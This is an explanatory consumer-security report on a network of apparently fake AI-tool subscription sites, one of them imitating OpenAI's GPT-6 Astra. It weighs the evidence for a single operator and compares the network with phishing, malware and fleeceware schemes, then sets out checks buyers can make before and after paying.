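The site that impersonated Malwarebytes was an older scheme that later used an AI builder. Somebody registered its domain in 2019 and began adding Malwarebytes branding in 2022, alongside Indonesian-language security articles. The site later went blank, then came back as a full copy of the Malwarebytes site. Malwarebytes found a tag in the page's code that pointed to v0, Vercel's AI builder. The fake site took payments through PayPal, but its owner had set up the payment screen to hide the merchant's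 name.

Some of the network's sites imitated software products, which other attackers have also used builders to do in bulk. Kaspersky's *Attacks using Syncro & AI-generated websites* describes a campaign that mass-produced pages resembling the official sites of various applications. Unlike the subscription sites, the campaign's pages distributed a remote-access program.

Rubín and colleagues reported that Gen blocked about 140,000 malicious AI-built sites between January and the end of August 2025, or roughly 580 a day. Nearly half were ordinary phishing pages, and about a quarter targeted people with cryptocurrency.

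PYMNTS's *Scammers Employ AI to Build Fake Versions of Real Websites* gives a separate count from the security company Netcraft. As of August 2025, Netcraft had identified close to 100,000 domains that were created with the help of illicit AI tools and impersonated 194 brands in 68 countries. The two totals may overlap, so adding them could count some sites twice.

Netcraft estimated that the AI-built sites it identified accounted for only 6% to 7% of all phishing, even when these tools were producing tens of thousands of fake sites. The share may well have grown since.

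### Did AI write the network's sites?

The reporting on the network doesn't show whether AI wrote any of its sites. Most of them sold AI tools or claimed to, but a person with a template could also have written those pages.

A Netcraft spokesperson said that determining whether AI generated a website is "not an exact science". AI website builders often put a new site on a free address that includes the builder's name, which reveals that AI made it. Without such an address, an AI-generated site can look like any other.

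Leftovers in the network's sites indicate that the code and some of the text came from the starter kit, but there is little evidence of where the rest came from. Someone who needed product descriptions for 100 sites in 2026 would probably have asked a chatbot because that would have been the easiest way to get them, but this is a guess.

There is weak evidence that Malwarebytes saw no obvious signs of AI in the subscription sites. Five days before the report on the network, Dasic (2026), in *AIが詐欺師による巧妙なウイルス対策ソフト更新ページの作成を支援* (roughly, "AI helps scammers create convincing antivirus renewal pages"), described how AI helped scammers make the fake Avast page. Having just written about that, Dasic would probably have mentioned similar signs in the subscription sites. But Dasic may not have looked for them, and a product description written by a chatbot can easily look like one written by a person.

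## How strong is the evidence of one operator and of fraud?

Malwarebytes inferred that a single operator or a close-knit group ran the whole network, and called the sites fake in its headline. Either claim could be true without the other, because an honest company can run 100 websites and unrelated scammers can buy the same website kit.

The evidence that one operator ran the sites is fairly good, though outsiders can't easily check it. The evidence of deception is strong for the imitation sites but much weaker for the sites with unfamiliar brands.

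### Shared files and related email addresses

The identical files are weak evidence of a single operator on their own. Every customer of the starter kit gets the same code, so two strangers who bought it in the same month would have the same checkout page and account settings. The files would be stronger evidence if they included unusual changes a buyer had made, but Dasic traces the similarities to the kit itself.

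The developers' email addresses are better evidence because they don't come with the kit. They are probably the addresses on the Google consent screens. If so, they are harder to dismiss, because Google limits which addresses developers can display there.

A likelihood ratio measures this difference. It is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if a rival explanation is true. A ratio near 1 means the evidence barely favors either explanation.

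Suppose someone picks two sites built with the kit and asks whether they have the same operator. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Evidence | Chance if one operator runs both sites | Chance if the operators are unrelated | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical underlying files | 100% | 80% | 1.25 |
| Closely related email addresses | 40% | 0.5% | 80 |

Suppose also that the odds of a common operator start at 1 to 50. Multiplying by 1.25 for the files brings them to 1 to 40, a probability of about 2%. Multiplying again by 80 for the email addresses brings them to 2 to 1, or about 67%. (This treats the two pieces of evidence as independent.)

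The final probability depends heavily on how often strangers' addresses look related. If 5% of unrelated pairs look related, instead of 0.5%, the second ratio falls to 8 and the final probability to about 17%.

The evidence for a single operator therefore depends heavily on what "closely related" means. Two webmail addresses that began "quillmarsh.dev1" and "quillmarsh.dev2" would almost certainly belong to the same person or team, but "aitools.support" and "ai.tool.help" might only show that two people sell AI tools.

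DomainTools' *The AI Frame Campaign Continues* shows how to treat this kind of evidence cautiously. The security company found one Gmail address behind several AI-branded browser extensions, which is a strong link between them. It also found a web domain with the same name as the address, but left open whether the domain was connected to the extensions.

### How the search could exaggerate the link

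Dasic opens by describing more than 100 sites linked by the same kit and by closely related developer information. If Malwarebytes also used those two features to search for sites, it would have left out any site that lacked them, so every site on its list would match. The number of matches would then be weaker evidence of a single operator than it seems.

If 1,000 unrelated people had each built one site with the kit (again an invented number), those sites would form 499,500 pairs. If 0.5% of the pairs had similar addresses by chance, nearly 2,500 pairs would match, or about five matches for each site. A researcher who started at one site and followed the matches from site to site could collect a large cluster with no common operator.

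If 100 addresses all contained the same odd name followed by a number, it would hardly matter how many other sites the researchers had looked at. If the similarities were vaguer, it would help to know how many sites had the kit's files but unrelated addresses. Finding 100 related addresses would be striking among 110 sites, but less so among 5,000.

### One builder or one owner?

Even if all the addresses lead to one person, that person may not own the sites. A freelance web developer could register each client's app with Google under the developer's own address. The addresses would then lead to the developer, while the clients ran the sites and took the money. A developer could also launch sites and then sell them.

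Malwarebytes has inferred a looser structure in a similar case. Its *Inside a network of 20,000+ fake shops* (2026) describes a cluster of shops built with Sellvia, a lawful American platform that supplies templates, product catalogues and payment processing. The shops seemed to have six templates, but these were two templates with cosmetic changes. All 20,000 domains led to 36 internet addresses, an average of more than 550 domains each.

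The company inferred from this that a core group managed the servers, templates and payments, while other operators registered domains and opened shops. SRLabs, a security company that investigated the BogusBazaar fake shops, describes a similar arrangement of a core team and franchisees.

The inference about the Sellvia shops is weaker if Sellvia hosted its customers' shops, because unrelated shops would then share servers just as they share templates. Malwarebytes doesn't discuss whether Sellvia did.

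Malwarebytes allowed that a "closely connected group" might be behind the subscription sites. That phrase could describe a core team and its franchisees, but it fits less naturally with a freelancer whose clients have never met.

### What would be better evidence?

Payment records would probably help most. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Growthmind Wisey Complaint* alleges that a group of companies sold subscriptions under dozens of brands and processed most transactions through connected PayPal accounts, and that those accounts handled nearly $700 million in the twelve months ending in September 2025. These are allegations, but shared accounts on that scale would be hard to explain as a coincidence.

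A security company looking at websites from outside usually can't get such records. Different payment accounts also wouldn't prove that the sites had different operators, since one operator could open several.

Custom code can also be strong evidence that sites share an operator. The security company Sansec describes a network of 4,880 confirmed fake stores that all used Medusa.js, a commerce system available to other shops. But the stores all loaded the same custom checkout code, which displayed a fake payment form and sent buyers' card details to a single server in Moldova. Unrelated shops would have no reason to send card details there.

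Old copies of a website can preserve a name that its owner later removed. For Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024), reporters compared several sites that seemed to belong to different companies. Copies saved by Google showed that at least three of one brand's sites had earlier named a company that the reporters had linked to other brands. The reporters also noticed very similar payment pages, but on the subscription sites that would be weak evidence of a single operator, because the kit supplies the checkout.

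Domain registration records may contain an owner's name or email address, though many owners hide these details. DomainTools used overlaps in such records to judge that three sites selling cloud and advertising accounts were likely the work of the same person or group.

An analytics identifier is a code that sends a site's visitor statistics to a particular account, so two sites with the same identifier usually have the same owner or manager. For the subscription sites, however, a researcher would have to check that the identifier hadn't come with the kit. Someone left the word "boilerplate" in the name of a paid plan, and could have left the kit's identifier in place too.

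Matching text written by the operators would be stronger evidence of a single operator than matching sample testimonials, which any two buyers of the same kit may have. Two strangers are unlikely to write the same long AI prompt, for example. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) reported on a network whose operators had left their prompts exposed in the sites' code.

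Google could probably settle much of the question, because it knows which accounts registered the apps.

A common operator or developer seems the most likely explanation for a large part of the network. Malwarebytes, which saw the addresses, wrote that the evidence "suggests" this, and that is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports. It is less certain that all the sites belong together.

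A buyer would have good reason to distrust a site like VoicesCloning if its operator also ran the imitation GPT-6 Astra site. If the two sites merely used the same kit, the imitation would be no evidence against VoicesCloning.

### Imitation misleads even if the tool works

A site that presents itself as GPT-6 Astra but has no connection to OpenAI misleads visitors about who is selling. Nobody needs to buy a subscription to establish that, but whether it is unlawful depends on how the country defines deception.

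Buyers may still get a working tool, even if the seller misled them about its identity. A seller with no connection to OpenAI could charge $89 a month and pass customers' questions to the real model through OpenAI's paid service for developers. The seller could also use a cheaper model under the same name, and many customers might not notice.

Wannenmacher (2026) reported a similar case in *Billiger Claude-Zugang lieferte fremdes Modell und stahl Zugangsdaten* (roughly, "Cheap Claude access supplied a different model and stole login details"), published on the same day as Dasic's report. According to Wannenmacher, a cheap, unofficial service for using Anthropic's model Claude returned answers from a different model, and its software stole Anthropic login details. A test of the imitation GPT-6 Astra site would therefore have to check both whether it returns answers and which model produces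 them.

### Unverified selling is a weaker charge

Much of the evidence against the unfamiliar-brand sites consists of missing information. Malwarebytes usually couldn't find a company name or business address, and it couldn't confirm the sites' claims about their users. That is a good reason not to pay, but it doesn't show that the claims are false.

The sample content is stronger evidence, because a site that lists the kit's sample companies as its customers is almost certainly making a false statement, even if only through carelessness.

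The lack of a free trial adds very little to the evidence. Dasic cautions that charging before use does not by itself make a site unsafe. Like the identical files, the practice is common whether the explanation is innocent or guilty.

A price list without a product can even be fairly innocent, because some founders advertise a product before building it to see whether anyone will click the button to buy. An honest founder would then tell visitors that the product wasn't ready, and would not keep their money. What happened after someone clicked therefore matters more than the price list.

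### What nobody has established

Dasic describes visits to the sites that went as far as the price list and account area. Neither that description nor Markovic's summary answers the questions below.

| Open question | What Malwarebytes observed | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone make a test purchase? | Paid plans and checkout pages | A record of a purchase and what followed |
| Did paying customers get a working tool? | No way to try one before paying | Test purchases or customers' accounts |
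| How did visitors arrive? | Landing pages | Advertising records or traffic data |
| How many victims were there? | No customer total it could confirm | Complaints and payment records |
| How much money did the sites make? | Advertised prices | Payment records |
| Who is the operator? | Related developer addresses | Records from Google, registrars or payment companies |

Test purchases would be the easiest of these to arrange. A researcher could pay for a month, use whatever service the site provided, then cancel and ask for a refund. The reasonable objections are that the money might go to a criminal and the card details would go to a stranger.

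One purchase would reveal little about the other sites. If 25 out of 100 sites gave paying customers a working tool, someone who bought from ten sites chosen at random would have about a 5% chance of missing all 25. Ten failed purchases would therefore make it unlikely that many more than a quarter of the sites worked, but some still could.

A purchase would also show whether the checkout handled cards properly. Malwarebytes found no fake password forms on the sites it examined, but that doesn't rule out fake card forms. SRLabs found that BogusBazaar sometimes used a fake form to capture a buyer's card details and display an error, then charged the same buyer for goods through a working payment page.

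SRLabs also found that most of BogusBazaar's customers received no goods and a few received cheap counterfeits. There is no similar finding about the subscription network. Everyone who paid may have got nothing, some may have got a poor but usable tool, or nobody may have paid.

The subscription sites could only harm people who visited them, and many may have had hardly any visitors. They may have found customers through advertising similar to that used by fake shops. Malwarebytes' article on fake shops cites industry data from late 2025 in which such shops made up 65% of the threats that security software blocked on social media. Facebook and YouTube were the main starting points.

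### Malwarebytes also sells protection from scams

Malwarebytes has a commercial reason to publicise scams and make them sound alarming. Its *Get peace of mind online* advertises protection against malware and online scams from $3.75 a month, and its *Scam Guard* promotes a tool for checking suspicious links. A headline that calls every site in the network fake serves that commercial interest better than one that distinguishes imitations from unknown sellers.

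This doesn't make the observations false. Dasic also reported details that made the story less dramatic, including that the kit was lawful and the Google login was genuine. Someone writing only to frighten customers would probably have left some of these out.

The company's article on fake shops is less careful. It says the shops exist to steal payment details and personal data, but describes no test order. It also tells readers that legitimate stores don't share layouts and product images under different names, although honest customers of a platform like Sellvia may well do so. The article ends by inviting readers to try Scam Guard. It does list the 36 internet addresses, so other researchers can check the technical link.

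Markovic's article for Help Net Security attributes the findings to Malwarebytes and describes no investigation of its own, so it does not independently confirm them. Its headline calls the people behind the sites "scammers", but the Malwarebytes passage it quotes about unfamiliar brands says only that it is difficult to establish who is selling or to verify the claims.

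## How does this differ from other schemes that use AI brand names?

Most scams that use an AI company's name do so to attract people looking for ChatGPT or Claude, then steal their card numbers or passwords or take control of their computers. The sites that Malwarebytes found instead offered the AI tool itself for sale at a stated price. That makes them closer to fleeceware, a kind of overpriced subscription app that was already common on phones, than to most phishing.

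### Why AI products attract imitators

AI companies release products so often that customers expect unfamiliar product names. In its June 2026 report on AI-themed scams, Microsoft traced one malicious program under names borrowed from GPT-5.5, Claude Code, Kimi, Gemma and several other AI tools. The people behind it seemed to pick whichever tool was in the news.

New models can also be expensive and hard to get, as GPT-6 Astra was. OpenAI launched it on 3 September 2026, 18 days before Dasic's report. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman told journalists he personally believed the company had reached AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work). On launch day, though, only a limited set of organisations could use the model. *GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's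 promise that all paying ChatGPT users would get it "over the coming days".

Most paying subscribers couldn't use GPT-6 Astra on launch day, according to *OpenAI Launched GPT-6 Astra to Headlines, Not to Paying Users* (2026), a post on The AI Downside, an anonymous blog critical of the industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the rollout "messy" on 4 September. The company gave paying users an extra reset of their usage limits for each day they had to wait.

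The rollout had reached some ordinary subscribers by then, but many of them couldn't find the model. Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex* explains why. Plus subscribers could use Astra in Work, an agent for longer jobs, and in Codex, a programming tool, but the usual chat window still listed an older model first. They needed a Pro plan to use Astra there, where OpenAI called it "GPT-6 Pro".

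Someone could already be paying OpenAI and have access to GPT-6 Astra without seeing that name where they normally typed their questions. A website with "GPT-6 Astra" at the top and three prices underneath would have looked simpler than the real service.

OpenAI then closed one of the plans, the $200 one, to new customers while it added capacity. Osmonbekov reported on 11 September in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (2026) that demand for Astra was straining the company's systems. The plan was open again by late November, but it may still have been closed when Dasic's report came out.

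Nobody has published a count of the people still waiting on 21 September. Most complaints date from the first week, so the queue had probably shrunk a lot by the 21st. The confusion over what each plan included probably lasted longer.

### The imitation site's prices beside OpenAI's

In June, OpenAI listed Plus at $20 a month and its cheaper Pro plan at $100 on a help page. In early September, it said the $100 and $200 Pro plans would be among those getting Astra in the chat window, while Plus customers would get it in Work and Codex. The table lists these prices in order with those of the imitation GPT-6 Astra site. The weekly message limits come from Notebookcheck's article of 7 September.

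| Plan | Per month | Over 12 months | Access to GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Plus | $20 | $240 | Work and Codex only |
| Imitation site, cheapest | $89 | $1,068 | Unknown |
| OpenAI Pro, cheaper plan | $100 | $1,200 | Also in chat, 50 messages a week |
| Imitation site, middle | $169 | $2,028 | Unknown |
| OpenAI Pro, dearer plan | $200 | $2,400 | Also in chat, 200 messages a week |
| Imitation site, top | $249 | $2,988 | Unknown |

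The imitation site's cheapest plan cost $89, $11 less than OpenAI's $100 plan, and its middle plan cost $169, $31 less than OpenAI's $200 plan. A price that is far too low is one of the better-known signs of a fake, but these prices were close enough to OpenAI's that they would not have raised that suspicion. Whoever set them may have looked at OpenAI's prices first, though prices like $89 and $169 are common in software, so the similarity could be chance.

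The top plan cost $49 a month more than OpenAI's most expensive plan for individuals. New customers couldn't buy OpenAI's $200 plan for at least part of September, so someone who had just found it unavailable might have paid extra for one that was available.

The imitation site compares worst with Plus. A person who chose its cheapest plan would have paid more than four times as much as a Plus customer, or $828 more over a year, without knowing whether they would get the real model.

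OpenAI has since added a plan at $500 a month, according to its *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* as it stood in late November. This helps impostors, because a $249 plan would now fall in the middle of the genuine price range. OpenAI bills Pro monthly and doesn't accept payment for several months in advance, so an offer of a full year of Pro would still contradict its rules.

A seller could easily have supplied the real model at these prices. Willison gives OpenAI's developer rates as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. (A token is a fragment of text, on average about three quarters of an English word.) A 500-token question with a 1,000-token answer would cost the seller 5.5 cents, so $89 would cover about 1,600 questions, or more than 50 a day for a month.

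Models like this one often generate hidden reasoning text before they answer, and developers normally pay for that text too. With 4,000 tokens of it per question, the cost rises to 25.5 cents, so $89 covers about 350 questions, or nearly 12 a day. Many customers would ask fewer, which would leave the seller a profit. OpenAI forbids Pro customers from reselling their access, so splitting one Pro account among several buyers would break its rules.

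### Card details

On 5 May 2026, Microsoft detected 4,500 emails that appeared to come from ChatGPT, 97% of them sent to people in South Africa. They were part of the larger campaign of false warnings about ChatGPT Plus payments, which sent around twenty times as many emails on its busiest day.

The button in the email sent the reader through several legitimate services before reaching the scam page, which helps a message get past email filters that check a link's reputation. The page was on a website that Microsoft thought had probably been hacked. There the victim entered a name and address, and then the card number, expiry date and security code.

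A thief who has those details can try to spend any amount anywhere until the bank blocks the card. On the imitation GPT-6 Astra site, a visitor would have agreed to a stated sum, such as $89 a month. The loss in a single month would probably be smaller, but while a bank has a decent chance of noticing a thief's purchases, it has much less reason to question a modest monthly charge that its customer approved.

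The two schemes also work on different people. The emails could frighten only people who had ChatGPT Plus or thought they did, and most recipients presumably had no subscription. The imitation site relied on people who wanted to subscribe and would arrive expecting to pay.

### Passwords and login codes

In October 2026 the security company Island described a set of sites that at first look very similar to the subscription network. The Hacker News' *Fake ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude Ad Portals Capture Credentials and MFA Codes* (2026) summarises the research. The sites advertised made-up tools for managing online ads, each with the name of a well-known AI product and its own sales pitch. The site using ChatGPT's name promised a Monday briefing on the customer's Google ads.

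Every site had a "Connect" button. Clicking it displayed a fake browser window inside the scammers' page, with a login form and an address bar showing Google's real address. The real browser never left the scammers' site, and anything the visitor typed went to the scammers.

Many accounts also require a one-time code, sent by text message or generated by an app, so a stolen password alone isn't enough to sign in. The scammers got around this by having an operator control the page in real time. While the victim waited, the operator tried the password on the real service, saw which kind of code it required, and made the page ask for the same kind. The operator could also reject a code and request another.

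This is nearly the reverse of the subscription sites, where the Google window was real, although the two windows might have looked the same. The fake window could not be dragged outside the page that contained it, but few people try to move a login window before using it.

The advertising portals also used the AI brand only as a pretext, to steal logins for Google, Meta, TikTok and Okta, a service that many companies use to manage staff logins. Accounts that control advertising budgets are probably worth more to a thief than an ordinary person's ChatGPT subscription.

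An earlier campaign also appears to have used an AI company's product name to target accounts at a different company. Between 20 and 22 April 2026, Microsoft observed emails to people at more than 2,000 organisations, accusing them of breaking the rules for using Claude and inviting them to appeal. The last page victims were sent to went offline before Microsoft could examine it, so the company inferred from technical overlaps with other attacks that it was a Microsoft login where the attackers could intercept the token that keeps a user signed in.

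The fake subscription sites reached people by email, and the researchers believe the false advertising portals did too. One of the portals used the name of Meta's AI agent Muse and appeared on 16 September, a little over a week after Meta launched the agent. The imitation GPT-6 Astra site also appeared soon after the real product.

### Malware

Other impostors have been much faster. On 24 April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its V4 model, and within hours somebody created a fake "DeepSeek-V4" page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Setting it up took about 45 minutes. Roughly four hours later, the first known victim downloaded the fake installer, which installed a program that steals passwords and other information.

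The page carried DeepSeek's logo and its genuine test results, copied from the official announcement. These results were more convincing than the unverified user counts on some of the subscription sites, because a sceptical reader who checked the results would have found them correct.

DeepSeek had not published V4 on GitHub, so there was no official page there to compare with the false one. The imitation Omegle site had a similar advantage. The false page also ranked high when Microsoft tried some likely searches four days after the launch. For one of them, it came first on Bing, above DeepSeek's official page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. On Google, the false page and two copies of it took three of the top four places. GitHub removed the page after Microsoft reported it.

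Scams can also attract victims with invented AI names. In March 2026 Microsoft found advertisements for an "Awesome AI Windows Plugin", which probably reached people through free film-streaming sites. One run of the campaign targeted more than 66,000 devices. The plugin did not exist, and the malware offered in its place carried a fraudulently obtained certificate that made it look like approved software. The subscription network also used unfamiliar brands with no history, but Malwarebytes found no malware on the sites it examined.

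Two reports from October 2026 cover schemes that are closer to the network's use of Google, because part of what the victim saw was genuine. *How Criminals Abuse Claude's Own Website to Spread Malware* (Moravec, 2026) describes a false "Download Claude" page on claude.ai, Anthropic's own site. Claude lets users publish conversations and small web pages, and the attackers used this feature to publish the page. They also bought Google ads to bring people to it.

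The page told Mac users to copy and run a command, which installed a program that steals passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency. Moravec found a second campaign that did much the same to Windows users. A thin banner on the Mac page warned that its content was "user-generated and unverified", which was accurate but easy to overlook beneath a genuine address.

*A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* (Keverenge, 2026) reports a similar trick on OpenAI's site. ChatGPT lets users make customised versions of the chatbot, and somebody named one "Plus 5.6" to make it sound like an official model. It sent people to a fake security check on another site, which persuaded them to run a harmful command.

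In these cases, the false pages were on Anthropic's and OpenAI's own sites, so the companies could remove them. The subscription sites used Google's real login page, which contained nothing false for Google to remove, except perhaps the name on the consent screen.

Checking the address still works against cruder schemes. *Making a typo when trying to access AI* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in November on a campaign that used misspelled versions of popular AI addresses to lead people to malware. Anyone who checked the address bar could have caught the misspelling. However, these victims may have been following security advice, which often tells people to type an address themselves instead of clicking a link.

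### Fleeceware, the closest precedent

Fleeceware is software that overcharges, usually by subscription, for functions available free or cheaply elsewhere. It generally doesn't steal passwords or infect anything. The security company Sophos wrote about it in 2020, when some phone apps charged more than $200 a month. Apple and Google then required developers to state their fees clearly and let people cancel a free trial before paying.

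In 2023, Sophos' *"FleeceGPT" mobile apps target AI-curious to rake in cash* described phone apps that traded on the name of the newly famous ChatGPT. At the time, people could use the basic version of ChatGPT for free on OpenAI's website, and the paid version cost $20 a month.

One Android app called itself "Chat GBT" and used a logo like OpenAI's. It locked after three questions and offered a three-day free trial, then charged $10 a month. The same developer's iPhone app charged $6 a week. Two other apps, AI Chat and Genie, charged $8 and $7 a week. A price of $8 a week looks small but adds up to $416 a year, compared with $240 for OpenAI's own subscription.

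The apps were also a nuisance to use without paying. Some cut their answers short, and one put a "Read More" link at the end that led to a subscription offer. AI Chat regularly interrupted people with an ad for its trial that they couldn't close for several minutes. Sophos thought the developers were mostly counting on customers to forget about the trial and then miss the charges. Deleting the app didn't cancel the subscription, which stayed on the customer's app store account.

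Sophos cites estimates from the tracking company Sensor Tower that the Android version of Chat GBT earned less than $5,000 in a month, while Genie earned more than $700,000. The label fits Genie least well, because the app did nearly everything it advertised and let anyone ask four questions a day for free. Some of its customers may have known about ChatGPT and preferred an app.

Subscription schemes have since spread beyond the app stores. In 2025 Bitdefender's *Active Subscription Scam Campaigns Flooding the Internet* described hundreds of convincing shop websites, selling products from shoes to electronics, that tricked people into monthly payments. Fox News' *'CyberGuy' warns of cyberscams costing Americans billions a year* probably covers the same campaign. Many of the sites gave the same address in Cyprus, and they often shared layouts and payment arrangements under different brand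 names.

Those shops didn't sell AI, but in other ways they resemble the subscription network more than Sophos' apps do, with polished websites, a great many brands and recurring charges. The shared address in Cyprus is a stronger link than anything Malwarebytes reported publicly, since website kits don't normally include a postal address.

### Is the network fleeceware?

The network's business model resembles fleeceware. It used AI's popularity to attract people, asked them to agree to a recurring payment, and apparently didn't need to steal a password. Its lowest prices were also similar to fleeceware's, since a plan under $10 a month costs about as much as Chat GBT did. But the top plan on the imitation GPT-6 Astra site cost about seven times as much per year as AI Chat.

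OpenAI's own prices probably made it possible for an unknown app to charge $249 a month. When OpenAI's paid plan cost $20, that price would have looked absurd. By September 2026 OpenAI was charging up to $200, and buyers had come to expect the best model to be expensive.

Fleeceware developers offer a free trial and hope people forget to cancel, whereas the subscription sites that Dasic examined offered no trial. This probably loses them many customers, but it means the operator doesn't have to build a tool for people who haven't paid.

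The subscription sites sell directly to buyers, without an app store. Sophos sharply criticized the stores, noting that Apple took 30% of a subscription in the first year and 15% after that. It argued that neither Apple nor Google had much financial reason to remove these apps. But Google did remove some of the apps that Sophos reported, and customers of both stores could find and cancel their subscriptions in one menu.

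The app stores also published complaints, whereas sellers with their own website choose every review that visitors see. Sophos found dozens of fake five-star reviews for Chat GBT's iPhone version, but they appeared alongside real ones, including one from a user who called it "just one big ad hub".

Some of the subscription sites also went further than Chat GBT by copying the names "GPT-6 Astra" and "DaVinci Resolve" exactly. Chat GBT's developer changed a letter and described the app as an alternative to ChatGPT, perhaps to stay within the stores' rules. A Chat GBT customer might have known that the app wasn't from OpenAI, but a customer of the imitation GPT-6 Astra site would have had far less reason to suspect that OpenAI didn't run it.

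Whether these sites count as "fleeceware" depends on what paying customers received, which is still unknown. If VoicesCloning can copy a voice but charges far more than its rivals, it is fleeceware in the ordinary sense. If the imitation GPT-6 Astra site passed questions to a real model, it was fleeceware under a false name. A site that took the money and supplied nothing would be a fraud, more like the fake shops that never send the goods.

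### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | What it takes | Is the login page real? | Familiar sign that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription network | Basic Google profile details, sometimes uploads, and payments if anyone paid | Yes, it is Google's | A genuine login address |
| ChatGPT Plus payment emails | Name, address and card details | No login page reported | A link that begins at a legitimate service |
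| False advertising portals | Passwords and login codes | No, it is a picture of one | The address shown in the login window |
| False DeepSeek V4 page | Passwords and other data, through malware | No login needed | A high search ranking on a well-known site |
| False instructions on claude.ai | Passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency, through malware | No login needed | The correct address and a padlock |
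| Misspelled AI addresses | Unclear, but they lead to malware | Not reported | Typing the address instead of following a link |
| ChatGPT-themed fleeceware | Recurring payments | No false login reported | A listing in an official app store |

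## What can a buyer check, and what can be done after paying?

Buyers can best avoid an imitation site by starting from the real maker's website instead of a search result, an advertisement or a link. If the brand is unfamiliar, there is no better-known site to start from, so buyers have to look for evidence about the seller and limit how much they could lose. Buyers who have already paid can cancel, ask their bank to stop further charges, and dispute the payments, but the deadlines are fairly short.

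### Before signing in

An impostor can copy OpenAI's logo, text and prices, but only OpenAI controls openai.com. Markovic reports that Malwarebytes recommends checking that the web address belongs to the product the buyer wants rather than trusting the logo or name. Buyers who already have a ChatGPT account can open it as usual and look for an upgrade there.

The check can fail when a buyer has to look up the right address. The fake DeepSeek page outranked DeepSeek's own page in some searches, and attackers bought Google ads for their fake Claude download page. Asking a chatbot isn't reliable either. TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reported in June that the scam-checking service Ask Silver had found fake shopping sites in AI-generated answers. It is safer to find the address in two unrelated places, such as an app store listing and a news article about the product.

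A buyer can next look for a company name and postal address, usually in the site's terms or privacy policy. They can check the company in a public register, and will need to know whom to pursue if a refund doesn't arrive. But an impostor can copy these details from a real company too, so they mean little unless that company's own website mentions the product.

Independent reviews can help. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) suggests comparing reviews from many sources and searching for the company's name plus "scam" or "complaint". But Malwarebytes has reported on a black market where businesses can buy top ratings or pay as much as $1,100 to have bad ones removed. A new site may also have no complaints because its first customers haven't seen their card statements yet.

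### On the consent screen

Before agreeing to share anything, the visitor can compare the application name and developer contact on Google's consent screen with the brand on the site. A mismatch is a good reason to stop. The developer chooses the name, though, and Google checks it only to a limited extent, so matching details offer little reassurance.

According to Google, the bottom of the screen also links to the app's privacy policy and terms the first time someone signs in. These are worth opening if the site didn't name a company.

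Google sends the site a visitor's name, email address and profile picture together, so the visitor has to accept sharing all three or leave. If the visitor leaves at this point, the site gets none of them.

### Before entering a card number

A buyer can use a trial to confirm that a tool exists and see roughly how well it works, but dishonest sellers can offer trials too. Fleeceware sellers, for example, relied on people forgetting to cancel them. The lack of a trial doesn't prove that a seller is dishonest.

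The FTC tells buyers to find out how to cancel before they give a card number, and not to buy if this isn't clear. It also warns about pre-ticked boxes, which may authorize further charges.

Visa's *Cancelled Merchandise/Services, Condition 13.7* requires sellers to show these terms on the checkout screen or on the pages a buyer goes through to check out. Having to search the whole site for them is a warning sign, and a screenshot of the checkout could help in a later dispute. Clear terms alone are weak evidence that a seller is honest, because a dishonest seller can copy them from another company.

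### Which check would have exposed the fake GPT-6 Astra site?

A buyer on the imitation site could have recognized it as fake by comparing its address with that of OpenAI's website. Starting from OpenAI's website would have avoided the imitation altogether.

Comparing prices would have been nearly as good a check. None of the imitation site's three prices matched OpenAI's, but a buyer would have had to look up OpenAI's list to notice.

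The other checks would have been less reliable. A search for reviews of "GPT-6 Astra" would mostly have found people discussing OpenAI's real model, and the buyer might have taken praise for that model as evidence for the imitation.

The application name might also have misled the buyer, if the consent screen showed "GPT-6 Astra", as Dasic's caption suggests. A free webmail address for the developer would have been a useful warning, but Markovic doesn't say whether this site had one.

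The missing trial would have settled nothing. A buyer might reasonably have assumed that OpenAI didn't give its most expensive model away.

### An honest start-up could fail the same checks

Suppose a student launched PaperLark, the invented study app, three weeks ago. She hasn't registered a company and doesn't want to publish her home address. Her consent screen shows a Gmail address, nobody has reviewed the app, and she offers no trial because each transcription costs her money.

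PaperLark looks almost exactly like one of the network's unfamiliar-brand sites. The address check doesn't help, since paperlark.example really is PaperLark's address. Every other check so far has produced a warning, so a buyer could wrongly conclude that the student is a fraud.

A buyer who knows almost nothing about the seller only has to decide how much to risk, not whether she is honest. Paying $9 by credit card for one month and testing the service with an unimportant recording is a small risk. A $2,000 annual plan is a much larger one, even if the chance of fraud is the same.

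The buyer can also ask the seller who runs the service, how refunds work and whether there is a sample of its output. The student could answer these questions in ten minutes. A scammer could answer them too, so a good reply doesn't prove the seller is honest, but a seller who won't give a name before the sale probably won't be more helpful afterwards.

The same approach would work for VoicesCloning, except that the test requires a voice recording. A buyer who can't identify the seller would do better to choose another service.

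### After signing in but not paying

Someone who signed in and then left should remove the site's connection to their Google Account. Google gives these steps:

1. Open the linked apps page in the Google Account.
2. Select "Sign in with Google", then the app, then "See details".
3. Select "Stop using Sign in with Google" and confirm.

After a person removes the site's connection to their Google Account, the site can't get later changes to their name, email address or picture. It can still keep the details it already has, and the person has to ask the site to delete them. Removing the connection doesn't cancel a subscription. Google explains in its troubleshooting guide that the Google Account and the account on the site are separate, so even deleting the Google Account could leave the account on the site in place.

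If someone deletes their account on the site, the site doesn't notify Google, and the app may still appear on the linked apps page. A person who wants to remove both the account and the Google link has to do so separately.

A buyer doesn't need to change their Google password after this kind of sign-in, because the site never received it. But the scammers in the fake Amazon Music scheme that Dasic described in October were after the Google login itself, so a victim of that scheme would need to change the password quickly. Anyone unsure which kind of page they used is safer changing it, which takes only a few minutes.

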